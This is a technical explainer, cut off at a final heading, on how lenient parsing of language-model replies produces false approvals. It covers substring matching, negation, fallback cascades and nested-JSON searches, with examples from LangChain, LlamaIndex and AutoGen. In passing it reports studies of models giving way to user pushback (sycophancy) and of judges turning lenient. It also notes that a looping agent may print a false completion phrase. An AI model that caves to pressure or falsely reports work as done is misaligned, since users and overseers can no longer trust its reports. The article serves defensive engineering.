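# False approvals from lenient parsing of language-model replies: how they arise and how to prevent them

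## How a program reads a decision from a model's reply

Language models produce text, but most software acts on values such as true or false. A company that wants a model to approve or reject something therefore needs a *parser*, ordinary code that finds the decision in the model's reply and passes a value such as `approve` or `deny` to the rest of the program. The *verdict* is the decision that the prompt asked for, chosen from a small fixed set. A *decision pipeline* is a system in which code acts on a verdict that it reads from a model's reply.

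A parser can record an approval when the model's reply did not approve (a *false approval*) or a denial when it did (a *false denial*). Both are errors in reading the reply, which are separate from errors in the model's judgement. If a model approves a padded hotel bill in valid JSON (the text notation for named fields that many such systems use), the parser is right to record an approval, even though the payment is wrong. Such errors of judgement can be common even when the format is correct. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that take customers' orders, the small model Gemma-2-2B always returned objects of the right form when its output was held to a JSON schema, but its unsafe-acceptance rate was 41.7%.

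### One expense claim, from prompt to payment

In this invented example, a company uses a model to review expense claims. An employee files a claim for a dinner that cost €84.

1. The program builds a prompt from the expense policy, the claim and an instruction to return `{"decision": "approve" or "deny", "reason": "..."}`.
2. It sends the prompt to the model's provider as a request, with settings that include a cap on the length of the reply. The cap counts tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.
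3. The provider sends back the reply text inside a wrapper of transport metadata: a status code, token counts, and usually a field that gives the reason why the model stopped writing. It may have finished, hit the cap, or run into a filter.
4. The parser turns the reply into a verdict.
5. The program acts. On `approve` it releases €84, and on `deny` it returns the claim to the employee with the reason.

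A lot of information can be lost between steps 3 and 4. The simplest parser takes only the reply text as its argument, so it doesn't receive the stop reason, which is the easiest way to detect that something went wrong.

### Five kinds of reply

The prompt allows two answers. The parser has to cope with five kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Approve | `{"decision": "approve", "reason": "Dinner is under the limit."}` |
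| Deny | `{"decision": "deny", "reason": "No receipt."}` |
| Refusal | `I can't assess this claim because the receipt contains medical details.` |
| Malformed | `The dinner is fine, but the taxi needs a receipt.` |
| Truncated or empty | `{"deci`, or no text at all |

In a *refusal*, the model or the provider's filter declines to do the task. This is not a verdict of deny, because the model has not found anything wrong with the claim. A *malformed reply* is complete but does not have the requested form. Some malformed replies contain a clear verdict (`Decision: deny` on its own line), while others, like the one in the table, contain none. Even valid JSON can be malformed in this sense. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports models that returned correct JSON with empty fields. A *truncated reply* stops before it is complete, usually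 at the token cap.

These extra kinds of reply can be common. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 *judges*, language models that grade or label another system's output, and classified the result of every call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. When asked which of two passages from a medical collection was more relevant to a query, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed outputs in 1,000 calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same prompts. Truncation can be just as common with the wrong settings. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's replies were cut off at 4,096 tokens, before they reached the verdict at the end.

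Now suppose the parser returns a Boolean, a value that is either true or false. In Python it might look like this (constructed):

```python
def is_approved(text):
    try:
        return json.loads(text)["decision"] == "approve"
    except Exception:
        return ...  # True or False
```

The last line must return something even when the parser finds no verdict, as with a refusal, an unclear reply or a truncated one. If it returns `True`, the company pays claims that the model never approved. If it returns `False`, the company tells employees that a review rejected their claims when no review took place. A third state, *undecided*, avoids both errors by recording that the parser could read no verdict. Raising an exception also counts as a third outcome, but only until a caller catches it and substitutes a default. That default determines whether the pipeline fails open, letting the payment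 proceed, or fails closed, holding it back.

### Why developers add fallbacks

After deploying a strict parser, developers usually find replies in the log that it failed to parse but any person could understand. The number of such replies depends heavily on the model and the task.

The broadest set of figures comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, who ran 36 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 15 benchmarks. The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to end its reply with "Final answer: X", and the researchers looked for that phrase with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which strings count as a match. Their failure rate is the share of replies that this method could not parse. A selection, in per cent:

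| Model | MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | DROP (questions on a passage) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
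| Llama-3 3B | 21.8 | 32.4 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 39.7 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

Larger models tend to follow the required format more often, but on MATH, Llama-3 70B followed it far less often than the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 did. The same 70B model followed it almost every time on MMLU, so a rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. Truncation probably caused some of the failures on hard mathematics, since the researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens and the requested line came last. Other failures are answers in the wrong format. For example, when asked what "the ISA" was in a passage on identity, Llama-3 1B correctly explained Identity Structure Analysis in a full sentence but never wrote "Final answer".

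A program can also misread answers even when it rarely fails to parse them. On the multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy was 23.8 points lower when scored with the regular expression than when scored with the reference labels. Parsing failures account for only 0.5 of those points. The other 23.3 come from replies where the expression extracted an answer but the comparison with the correct answer went wrong.

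None of these is a current frontier model, and multiple choice is only a rough stand-in for approve or deny. *JudgeSense* comes closer on both counts. In its factuality task, judges are told to answer YES or NO to whether a statement is correct. The rate of malformed replies rounded to zero for 17 of the 25 judges and ranged from 0.4% to 11.4% for the other eight, with Qwen3.8-27B having the highest rate.

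Asking for JSON adds new ways to fail. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, stated a schema in the prompt and checked 3,997 replies from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models against it. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. His schema was much stricter than the expense reviewer's, with length limits and patterns for identifiers, so a two-field verdict should fail less often. But the most common cause of failure, which can occur with any schema, was a markdown fence, a line of three backticks above and below the JSON that marks it as a block of code. Fences caused 681 of the 1,126 failures. A model's use of fences can also change between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 502 attempts, while they caused 61.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures. A routine model upgrade can therefore break a working parser. Invalid JSON syntax is less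 common. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found it in under 2% of replies for 19 of 21 models, though the rate for GPT-OSS 20B was 13.2%.

So the developer adds a *fallback*, a looser method that the parser tries when the stricter one fails. Removing a code fence is among the least harmful fallbacks. Later, a reply puts the decision one level deeper in the JSON, so the developer adds a search for the field. Another reply is in prose, so the developer adds a search for the word "approve". The result is a *fallback cascade*, in which the parser tries several methods in order and uses the first result it gets.

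*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, documents a cascade of this kind with six levels. The parser looks first for CORRECT or INCORRECT inside a LaTeX box command, then for the same words in bold, then for a label such as "verdict:", then for a reply that opens with the word, then for set phrases such as "the solution is". Finally, it takes whichever of the two words occurs last anywhere in the text, a level the paper rates as low confidence. Most verdicts came from the box when models had 8,192 tokens to write in, but from levels four to six when they had only 10. If nothing matches, the verdict is "Undefined". *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, is stricter. Its parser accepts a number of recognised variants, marks missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions as invalid, and never infers a verdict from free text. Both projects have a separate result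 for replies without a readable verdict, which `is_approved` lacks.

Developers can also reduce the need for fallbacks by using *structured output*, a provider feature that constrains the reply to a given JSON schema. After truncation problems in its pilot, *Pinned and Still Unstable* switched to schema-constrained replies, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. At 99.8%, 100,000 calls would still leave 200 without a valid verdict.

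### Where these parsers sit, and who notices the error

Programs act on a model's approval in many settings besides expense claims. In software development, a merge gate asks a model whether a code change meets its requirement and lets the change into the main codebase if the answer is yes. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, point out that in automated pipelines such a judgement may trigger or block the next step. Their fullest prompt asks for YES or NO, then a justification, then corrected code if the answer was NO, so the parser has to find one word that may be followed by a page of other text. A *guard model* labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe, and "safe" is the approval. Automatic graders pass or fail an answer. An agent, a model that works through a task in repeated steps, often runs in a loop that ends when a model reports the task complete, so a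 false approval ends the loop with the work unfinished. In eligibility and payment decisions, such as expense review, a false approval leads directly to money being paid out wrongly.

In most of these systems, false denials are more likely to be noticed than false approvals. An employee whose valid claim is denied will complain to the finance department. An employee whose invalid claim is approved has no reason to report it, and the record looks like that of any other approved claim. A merge gate is a partial exception because a bad change may break something later, but the people who investigate will look at the code or the model's judgement before they suspect the function that read the reply. This is an inference from people's incentives, not a measured result. If it is right, it also explains why parsers get looser over time. Each complaint about a false denial gives developers a reason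 to add another fallback, but they get no complaints about false approvals that would prompt them to make the parser stricter.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that read INCORRECT as CORRECT. The researchers found the error because the totals contradicted transcripts they had read by hand.

Some arithmetic shows how a small format problem adds up. The inputs are illustrative. Let *N* be the number of decisions in a month, *f* the share of replies outside the requested format, *u* the share of those that are refusals or unclear, and *a* the share of these that the fallbacks read as approval. Then

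false approvals = *N* × *f* × *u* × *a*.

If a program makes 100,000 decisions a month, 0.5% of the replies (500) are out of format, and 40% of those (200) are refusals or unclear, then reading half of them as approval produces 100 false approvals a month. Going by *JudgeSense*, 0.5% is realistic for some models on a yes-or-no question and far too low for others. The 40% could easily be higher, since refusals alone made up 249 of the 417 replies without a verdict in the medical example. The final half is a guess, and the true share depends almost entirely on how the developer wrote the fallbacks. Doubling any one of these inputs doubles the number of false approvals.

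With these numbers, the fallbacks look like a success. Of the 500 replies that left the format, 300 contain a verdict, and if the cascade reads them correctly, it spares 300 employees a delay. The 100 false approvals are one in five of the replies that left the format, but only 0.1% of all decisions. An auditor who rereads 200 decisions chosen at random therefore has an 82% chance of finding no false approvals (0.999 to the power of 200), and would need to reread about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

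## Keyword matching on free text

The last fallback in a cascade is usually a search for a word. It works on a reply in any layout, and it passes the first few tests that a developer tries, since most replies that contain "approve" do approve. In Python it takes one line:

```python
approved = "approve" in reply.lower()
```

The operator `in` checks whether one run of characters occurs anywhere inside another, called a *substring* match. It ignores word boundaries and the surrounding sentence. The replies and short code samples below are invented unless the text names a source.

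### One label inside another

```python
"approve" in "i disapprove of this claim."   # True
"safe" in "verdict: unsafe"                  # True
"correct" in "incorrect"                     # True
```

English forms many negative labels by adding a prefix to the positive one, as in valid and invalid, eligible and ineligible, complete and incomplete, and relevant and irrelevant. A search for the positive label therefore also matches the negative one, which turns denials into approvals. The reverse error doesn't occur because no positive label in these pairs contains its negative.

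The parser in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* misread INCORRECT as CORRECT in this way. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way to the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers asked a small model trivia questions, pushed back on each answer with a line such as "Are you sure?", and recorded its second answer. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each final answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR.

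The first judged run of the pilot, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced 190 CORRECT, 0 INCORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and 0 UNCLEAR. It also put the model's accuracy before any pushback at 100%. The parser tested for the substring CORRECT first, roughly like this:

```python
if "CORRECT" in verdict:
    return "CORRECT"
elif "INCORRECT" in verdict:
    return "INCORRECT"      # no reply ever gets here
```

Any text that satisfies the second test has already satisfied the first. The ten RETRACTED verdicts survived only because that word doesn't contain CORRECT.

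The researchers noticed the bug because both numbers were impossible. A model with 1.5 billion parameters does not answer every question in TriviaQA, the trivia set they used, correctly, and they had read transcripts in which the model settled on "Venus", a wrong answer. Episode counts elsewhere in the paper imply that the model initially answered 24 of the 50 pilot questions correctly. The bug would also have erased the main result. In the full study, this model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of episodes, but that figure would have been zero with a parser that never returns INCORRECT.

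They fixed this by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. Either change alone would have been enough for a one-word verdict. They had stored the transcripts and graded them in a separate step, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took about 1,000 judge calls per model. A company that finds the same bug in its expense reviewer can recheck its logs just as easily, but it will already have paid the wrongly approved claims.

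The bug was also unusually easy to notice because it removed a whole category of verdicts, and everyone expected the model to fail often. The same bug would be harder to notice at a company where 95% of expense claims are valid. The approval rate would rise only from 95% to 100%, and the finance department might think that employees were following the rules.

### Negation

The usual fix for substring errors is to match whole words. In a regular expression, `\b` marks a word boundary, the point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character or the start or end of the text. The pattern `\byes\b` matches "yes" but not "yesterday". There is also a boundary between a hyphen and a letter, so `\bcompliant\b` still matches inside "non-compliant".

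Whole-word matching does nothing about negation:

```python
reply = "I can't say yes until I see the receipt."
re.search(r"\byes\b", reply, re.IGNORECASE)   # finds "yes"
```

A developer who sees this reply in a log may add a list of negating words and treat "approve" as a denial when one of them comes shortly before it:

```python
r"\b(not|never|cannot|can't)\b.{0,20}\bapprove\b"
```

Checking for a listed negation word before "approve" catches "I cannot approve this". It misses "I'm unable to approve this" and "I'd hesitate to approve this", which contain no listed word, and "Approve? Not without a receipt", where the negation comes after "approve". It also misses "I can’t approve this" if the model writes a curved apostrophe and the pattern has a straight one, a difference that is hard to see on a screen. The check can also misread an approval as a denial, as with "I see no reason not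 to approve this".

Each of these replies could be caught by adding another pattern, but the list would never be complete, because English can withhold approval in any number of ways. When the pattern misses a negation, the plain search for "approve" runs next and succeeds, which produces a false approval.

### Words that a reply mentions without asserting

A reply can contain the approval word with no negation near it and still not approve. A model that has trouble with a claim often repeats the instruction:

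```python
reply = 'You asked for "approve" or "deny", but the receipt is unreadable.'
"approve" in reply.lower()   # True
```

Other replies use "approve" to state a condition ("I would approve this with a receipt") or to say who can approve the claim ("Only a manager can approve this"). The model may also quote the word from the claim itself. Suppose an employee writes "please approve" in the comment field, and the model rejects the claim, replying that the comment "please approve" does not replace a receipt. The parser finds "approve" in the quotation and records an approval, even though the comment did not persuade the model.

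The sycophancy study measured how large this kind of error can be in a related task. The researchers graded the second answers both with the judge and with a substring search for the right answer or one of its known variants. The substring search fails on "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which contains "Mars" even though the model is abandoning that answer. The judge's labels differed from the substring labels in 134 of 772 episodes for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 170 of 792 for Llama-3.2-1B. Substring grading underestimated how often the models gave way by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

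Those figures probably overstate the problem for an expense reviewer. A model that has just changed its answer under pressure is especially likely to name the answer it is dropping, whereas a model that reviews a claim once is less likely to name both verdicts. The comparison also treats the judge's labels as correct, though the researchers checked them only partially, by reading edge cases. But the errors fit the pattern in the examples above, since most of the replies that the search misread mentioned the right answer while abandoning it, and the search marked them correct.

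### First match, last match and the order of tests

When both labels occur in a reply, the parser needs a rule for choosing between them. Many parsers go by position:

```python
words = re.findall(r"\b(approve|deny)\b", reply.lower())
verdict = words[0]      # first match; words[-1] gives the last
```

Whether a parser should take the first or last match depends on where the prompt asks for the verdict. Taking the first match works when the reply opens with the verdict and then explains it, but it misreads "At first sight I would approve this, but the receipt is from March. Deny." Taking the last match works when the model reasons before it decides, but it misreads "Deny. I would approve it with a receipt." The fullest code-review prompt that Jin and Chen tested puts YES or NO first, while the long prompt in *SLMJury* puts the verdict after the reasoning. If a developer changes the prompt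 to ask for reasoning first but keeps a parser that takes the first match, it may misread any reply that discusses both options.

A chain of `if` and `elif` tests ignores where the labels appear in the reply. When both labels appear, the parser returns the one it tests for first. If it tests for approval first, "Deny. I would approve it with a receipt" releases the money. If it tests for denial first, it reads that reply correctly, and it also stops reading "disapprove" as "approve" as long as "disapprove" is among the denial words. However, it then produces a false denial on replies such as "I first meant to deny this, but the receipt is valid, so approve."

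The order of two lines of code therefore determines what happens to ambiguous replies. Checking for denial first is safer for a payment system, though complaints about false denials may lead a later developer to swap the lines.

### LangChain's BooleanOutputParser

LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, has a class that turns a reply into `True` or `False`. By default it looks for YES and NO. Its matching rule has gone through three versions, and each change addressed a real complaint.

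The first version raised an error if a reply differed even slightly from the expected word. A contributor hit this error while using a filter that asks a model whether a document is relevant to a question. The model replied "Not relevant (NO)", which clearly meant no, but the program stopped. On 25 February 2024, LangChain (2024) merged the contributor's change to make the parser "more robust to non-binary responses". The second version converted the reply to capitals, searched it for YES and NO as substrings, and raised an error if it found both.

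NO is a bad substring to search for because it also occurs in NOW, NOT, KNOW and CANNOT. A reply such as "NOW this is relevant (YES)" contains both YES and NO, which raised an error. In the third version, LangChain switched to matching whole words. A reviewer asked whether splitting the text at spaces would be enough. The contributor answered that this would leave the brackets on "(YES)", whereas the regular expression strips them. A January 2026 copy of the LangChain 0.3 source still has the whole-word rule, along with a branch that the reviewer had pointed out could never run.

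The table shows the results of applying the second and third versions, as written, to six replies. The first two replies come from LangChain's tests, and the other four are invented.

| Reply | Substring version | Whole-word version |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant (NO) | False | False |
| NOW this is relevant (YES) | error | True |
| The receipt is dated yesterday. | **True** | error |
| I can't say yes. | **True** | **True** |
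| I cannot say yes. | error | **True** |
| No doubt about it: YES | error | error |

The third version does better overall on the first three replies. It parses both of the library's examples correctly and no longer matches YES in "yesterday".

The fifth row shows a case that whole-word matching made worse. Under the substring rule, "I cannot say yes" raised an error because CANNOT contains NO, and so did any reply that combined "yes" with "not", "none" or "nothing". This accidental check missed contractions such as "can't", but it caught many negated replies. Whole-word matching removed it, and "I cannot say yes" became an approval. The tests in the change cover NOW, replies that contain both YES and NO in either order, and a reply that contains neither, but they don't include a negated yes.

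Raising an error when a reply contains both words is still worthwhile. This rejects some readable replies, like the last one in the table, but it stops the parser from returning YES or NO for "You asked for YES or NO, and I can't tell."

### LlamaIndex's test for "yes"

LlamaIndex is another open-source library, mainly for applications that answer questions from a collection of documents. One of its classes, `FaithfulnessEvaluator`, uses a judge to check whether the documents support an answer. LlamaIndex's *Faithfullness* (the page's own spelling) prints the source code. In a copy from June 2026 the test is:

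```python
if "yes" in raw_response_txt.lower():
    passing = True
```

An earlier copy of the LlamaIndex page, from September 2025, has the same test. This is the loosest matcher in the section. It has no whole-word rule and no search for "no", so a reply with both words passes. "I can't say yes" passes as well. So does this one:

`No. The context never mentions Bayesian methods.`

A search for "yes" anywhere in a reply also matches "Bayesian", "eyes", "polyester" and the surname Reyes. A judge that answers only NO avoids this problem, but each sentence of explanation adds a small risk of a false approval. The risk depends on the subject of the documents, and would be far higher for an index of statistics papers than for one of tax forms.

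Replies without "yes" count as failures, so an empty reply does not pass. An optional setting raises an error on an invalid response, but it treats every reply without a "yes" as invalid, including a clear NO. A caller who turns it on can't tell a rejection from an unreadable reply. The same page documents a second class, `AnswerRelevancyEvaluator`, that does distinguish them. If its parser returns neither a score nor reasoning, it sets a separate field that marks the result as invalid.

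This class scores answers, so no money depends directly on it. A false approval inflates the score, which matters if a team uses the score to decide whether a system is ready for release.

### Stop phrases in agent loops

Loops that run until a model approves the work depend on the same kind of match. AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which several agents exchange messages, has a stop condition called `TextMentionTermination`. The tutorial Microsoft's *Termination* pairs an agent that writes a haiku with a critic. The critic's instructions are to give feedback and to respond with "APPROVE" once the writer has dealt with it. The run ends after ten messages or when the text APPROVE appears:

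```python
text_termination = TextMentionTermination("APPROVE")
```

In the tutorial's sample run, the critic praises the poem and writes APPROVE on its own line, and the run stops as intended. But according to Microsoft's API reference, *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the condition ends the conversation "if a specific text is mentioned". A critic that writes "I can't APPROVE this yet, the first line has four syllables" would end the run with the fault still in the poem. If the match is a plain substring search, DISAPPROVE would end it too.

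The example also lets the writer end the review of its own work. The condition takes an optional list of agents whose messages count, but the tutorial leaves it out, so a message from the writer such as "I've fixed the first line, please APPROVE" would count as an approval. Naming the critic as the only source prevents this, but the critic can still end the review by mentioning the word without approving the work.

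The tutorial then shows a better method, in which the developer gives the critic a function called `approve` and a different condition, `FunctionCallTermination`, ends the run when the critic calls it. The program receives the call as a separate event containing the function's name, so ordinary prose about approving cannot trigger it. This method does not stop the critic from misjudging a bad poem and approving it.

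AutoGen itself is giving way to a newer product. Microsoft (2026) describes Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen and to Semantic Kernel, another of its toolkits, and AutoGen's README, in which Microsoft announces version 1.0 of Agent Framework, encourages existing users to migrate. Migration doesn't necessarily remove the text match. A guide hosted by Mintlify, and so not on Microsoft's own site, shows how to rebuild an AutoGen review loop in the new framework. It tells the editor agent to end with APPROVED if satisfied, and then checks for that word in a function the developer writes:

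```python
if "APPROVED" in last_message.text:
```

The prompt specifies that APPROVED should come at the end of the message, but the code accepts the word anywhere. The reply "This can't be APPROVED until the figures have sources" would therefore make the code output "Content approved."

Coding agents use similar loops, often for much longer tasks. In the plugin that Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes, Claude works on the same task repeatedly until it outputs a phrase chosen by the user, the "completion promise", or reaches an iteration limit. A free-text search for a bare word such as DONE could easily end the loop too early, because progress reports often contain sentences like "The setup is done, and next I'll write the tests." The example prompt in the plugin's README, *ralph wiggum*, avoids this by having the model put the phrase between promise tags, which rarely appear by accident.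 The tags don't help if the model quotes the whole tagged phrase while explaining what it will output later.

The README also notes that because the plugin matches one exact string, a user cannot set up one phrase for success and another for being blocked. It recommends relying on the iteration limit as the main safeguard. A stuck agent therefore has no phrase for reporting that it is stuck. It can keep going until the limit, or it can output the completion phrase when the work isn't complete. The plugin's prompt, as quoted in the forum post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, tells the model not to output a false promise even if it believes the task is impossible. That instruction may well reduce false completions, but the code that matches the phrase cannot check whether the model followed it. Accepting a second phrase for "blocked" would let a stuck agent stop without claiming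 that the work is complete.

### Two published cascades

*SLMJury* uses a cascade of six levels, the last of which searches the whole text. To avoid matching the "correct" inside "incorrect", this level uses a *negative lookbehind*, a condition in the regular expression that rejects "correct" when "in" comes directly before it. Every level uses the last match, on the reasoning that a model's final statement is its settled verdict.

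Suppose a judge limited to a few words replies "Not correct." The reply has no box, no bold text and no label such as "verdict:". The fourth level looks for a reply that begins with "correct" or "incorrect", and the fifth looks for set phrases such as "the solution is", so neither matches. The sixth level finds "correct" without "in" before it and no "incorrect" anywhere in the reply, so according to the published description, the verdict is Correct.

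Bold text and boxes don't help if the judge puts the negation inside them. The patterns for those levels match only the label alone, so "NOT CORRECT" in bold passes to the sixth level, which reads it as Correct. The last-match rule can also fail without any negation. "There is an incorrect step in line 3; the correct total is 42" rejects the answer, but the last keyword in it is "correct". A judge might naturally write this, since explaining an error often means giving the right value.

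*SLMJury* does not report how many verdicts came from the sixth level alone, so the effect on its results is unknown. It reports that 60 to 65% of the errors of its three best judges, in the ten-token setting, accepted a wrong answer, and connects this with a known bias of judges towards acceptance. A parser that reads "not correct" as Correct can also cause wrong answers to be accepted. The parser's share of these errors is probably small for strong judges that nearly always answer in one word, but the published figures don't separate parser errors from judge errors. The study's "instruction following rate" doesn't separate them either, because it counts every reply from which the parser got a verdict, even one that merely mentions "correct" somewhere.

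*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when the prompt describes what a low score will mean for the model under review. Judges are asked to reply in three lines: a verdict of SAFE or UNSAFE, a score from 1 to 5, and a one-sentence reason. A four-stage cascade then parses the safety verdict, running the stages in order until one gives a result.

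1. A search for UNSAFE and then SAFE, in any letter case, on the verdict line.
2. A set of regular expressions for variants such as "not safe", "is unsafe" and "deemed safe".
3. The score, where 1 or 2 means UNSAFE, 4 or 5 means SAFE, and 3 decides nothing.
4. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, which reads the reply and chooses one of the two labels.

The first stage searches for UNSAFE before SAFE because the word UNSAFE contains SAFE. It looks only at the verdict line, so the judge's explanation can't affect the result, which is an advantage over *SLMJury*'s last level. But if the verdict line reads "Verdict: not safe", the search for UNSAFE fails and the search for SAFE succeeds, so the first stage returns SAFE. The second stage, which has a pattern for this phrase, never runs.

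If the judge leaves out the verdict line and writes "This response is not safe", the first stage finds nothing to search, the second stage runs, and the result is UNSAFE. The cascade, as the paper describes it, therefore classifies "not safe" correctly here but misclassifies it on the verdict line, even though a reply with that line follows the requested layout more closely. Running the patterns for negated forms before the keyword search would fix this case.

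The third stage treats high scores as safe, but the baseline prompt, as printed in the paper, asks for a score from 1 to 5 without defining either end. If a judge took 5 to mean "most dangerous", its worst ratings would be read as SAFE whenever it gave no usable verdict.

Gupta and colleagues report that the cascade obtained a label for all 18,240 judgements. That figure is less informative than it looks because the fourth stage forces a model to choose between two labels, and the model will pick one for almost any text, including a refusal. *SLMJury* can return Undefined instead. These parsing weaknesses do not account for the leniency that Gupta and colleagues found, up to 9.8 percentage points fewer UNSAFE verdicts. The same parser read the replies under every prompt, so misreading "not safe" could create a difference between prompts only if it happened more often under some than others.

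### Eight replies against four matchers

The table below shows how four matchers classify eight constructed replies from the expense reviewer. All four matchers ignore case, treat "approve" as approval and both "deny" and "disapprove" as denial, and return undecided if they find none of these words.

- **Approval first** searches for "approve" as a substring, then for the denial words.
- **Denial first** runs the same searches in the opposite order.
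- **Last word** matches whole words only and takes the last one.
- **Conflict check** matches whole words only and returns undecided if it finds both an approval and a denial, as LangChain's current rule does by raising an error.

Bold marks a false approval.

| Reply | Meaning | Approval first | Denial first | Last word | Conflict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I disapprove of this claim. | deny | **approve** | deny | deny | deny |
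| I can't approve this without a receipt. | no approval | **approve** | **approve** | **approve** | **approve** |
| You asked me to approve or deny. I need the receipt first. | no verdict | **approve** | deny | deny | undecided |
| Deny. I would approve it with a receipt. | deny | **approve** | deny | **approve** | undecided |
| The manager who can approve this is on leave. | no verdict | **approve** | **approve** | **approve** | **approve** |
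| Claim denied: the hotel was not pre-approved. | deny | **approve** | **approve** | undecided | undecided |
| I first meant to deny this, but the receipt is valid, so approve. | approve | approve | deny | approve | undecided |
| Approved. | approve | approve | approve | undecided | undecided |

Six of the eight replies do not approve the claim. Approval first pays all six, denial first and last word each pay three, and the conflict check pays two. The replies were chosen to cause trouble, so these counts are not error rates. The conflict check also recognizes neither of the two genuine approvals, including the plain "Approved.", because "approved" does not match the whole word "approve". Adding "approved" to the list of approval words would fix that reply but turn the hotel claim in the sixth row into a false approval, because the hyphen in "pre-approved" counts as a word boundary and "denied"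 is not on the list of denial words.

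## Searching nested JSON for a verdict field

A strict parser can miss the verdict in a valid JSON reply if the structure differs from the one requested. When asked for `{"decision": "approve"}`, a model may nest the object inside another one (`{"result": {"decision": "approve"}}`), rename the field to `verdict`, or put the object in a list. The usual fallback searches every level of the JSON and returns the field wherever it appears.

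Suppose the company has simplified its expense prompt, which now asks for a Boolean and gives the model an example to copy: `{"approved": true, "reason": "Dinner is under the limit."}`. The fallback might look like this (as before, replies and code are constructed unless the text names a source):

```python
def find_key(node, key):
    if isinstance(node, dict):
        if key in node:
            return node[key]
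        children = node.values()
    elif isinstance(node, list):
        children = node
    else:
        return None
    for child in children:
        found = find_key(child, key)
        if found is not None:
            return found
    return None
```

The function is *recursive*, meaning it calls itself on everything inside the data, and *depth-first*, meaning it follows each branch to the end before starting the next. Developers can also get such a search ready-made. The Python library *jsonparse*, described in its documentation as "ctrl-f for json", has a function with the same name, `find_key`. The sample data in its quickstart illustrates the difficulty, since the field `key1` occurs at three depths with a different value each time.

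### The path carries the meaning

The *path* to a value is the sequence of field names and list positions that leads to it, such as `checks[0].approved`. `find_key` returns the value and discards the path. Suppose the model can't read a receipt and replies:

```json
{
  "status": "cannot_assess",
  "reason": "The receipt is unreadable.",
  "checks": [
    {"rule": "dinner under 100 euros", "approved": true},
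    {"rule": "receipt matches amount", "approved": null}
  ]
}
```

A call to `find_key(data, "approved")` then runs as follows.

1. The outer object has the fields `status`, `reason` and `checks`. None of them is `approved`, so the function turns to their values.
2. The values of `status` and `reason` are strings, which contain no fields, so both calls return `None`.
3. The value of `checks` is a list, so the function goes through its items in order.
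4. The first item has a field called `approved`. The function returns its value, `True`, and the search ends.

The company pays €84. The function encountered the string "cannot_assess" during its search but skipped it, because it was searching for a field name and that string was a value. The function never reached the second check.

The same thing happens with other replies in which `approved` refers to something besides the claim:

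| Path to the value `true` | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `result.approved` | The claim passes. |
| `checks[0].approved` | The dinner is under the limit. |
| `if_receipt_supplied.approved` | The claim would pass with a receipt. |
| `previous_decision.approved` | A manager approved a similar claim in March. |
| `claim.trip.approved` | The employee had permission to travel. |

The developer wrote the search for replies like the one in the first row, but it returns `True` for all five replies. In the last row, the model has copied part of the claim form into its reply, so the value comes from the company's own data rather than from a judgement by the model.

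A *breadth-first* search, which checks each level before going deeper, would fix some cases. If a reply contains both `checks[0].approved` and `result.approved`, the search returns the second because it is less deeply nested. This does not help when the only `approved` in the reply is the wrong one, as in the hypothetical in the third row. Collecting every match and rejecting the reply if the values differ has the same limitation, because there is only one value to check.

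The depth-first version's verdict also depends on the order in which the model writes the fields. For `{"policy": {"approved": true}, "final": {"approved": false}}` it returns `True`, and with the two fields swapped it returns `False`. The internet standard for JSON gives this order no meaning. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259; Bray, 2017) defines an object as an unordered collection and notes that libraries differ in whether they expose the order at all.

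A small slip in the code makes the search much worse. Many programmers would shorten `if found is not None` to `if found`. In Python that condition fails for `False` as well as for `None`, so the search treats a denial in one branch as if it had found nothing and continues into the next:

```python
data = {"result": {"approved": False},
        "checks": [{"approved": True}]}
find_key(data, "approved")   # False as written above, True with "if found"
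```

The shortened version passes an obvious test, `{"result": {"approved": false}}`. It finds no other match and returns `None`, which the calling code treats as false, so the claim goes unpaid as expected. The error appears only when a denial also includes a passed check, as a detailed denial often would. The longer version has a milder form of the same fault, because it skips an explicit `null` inside a wrapper and keeps searching.

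### Cutting JSON out of prose

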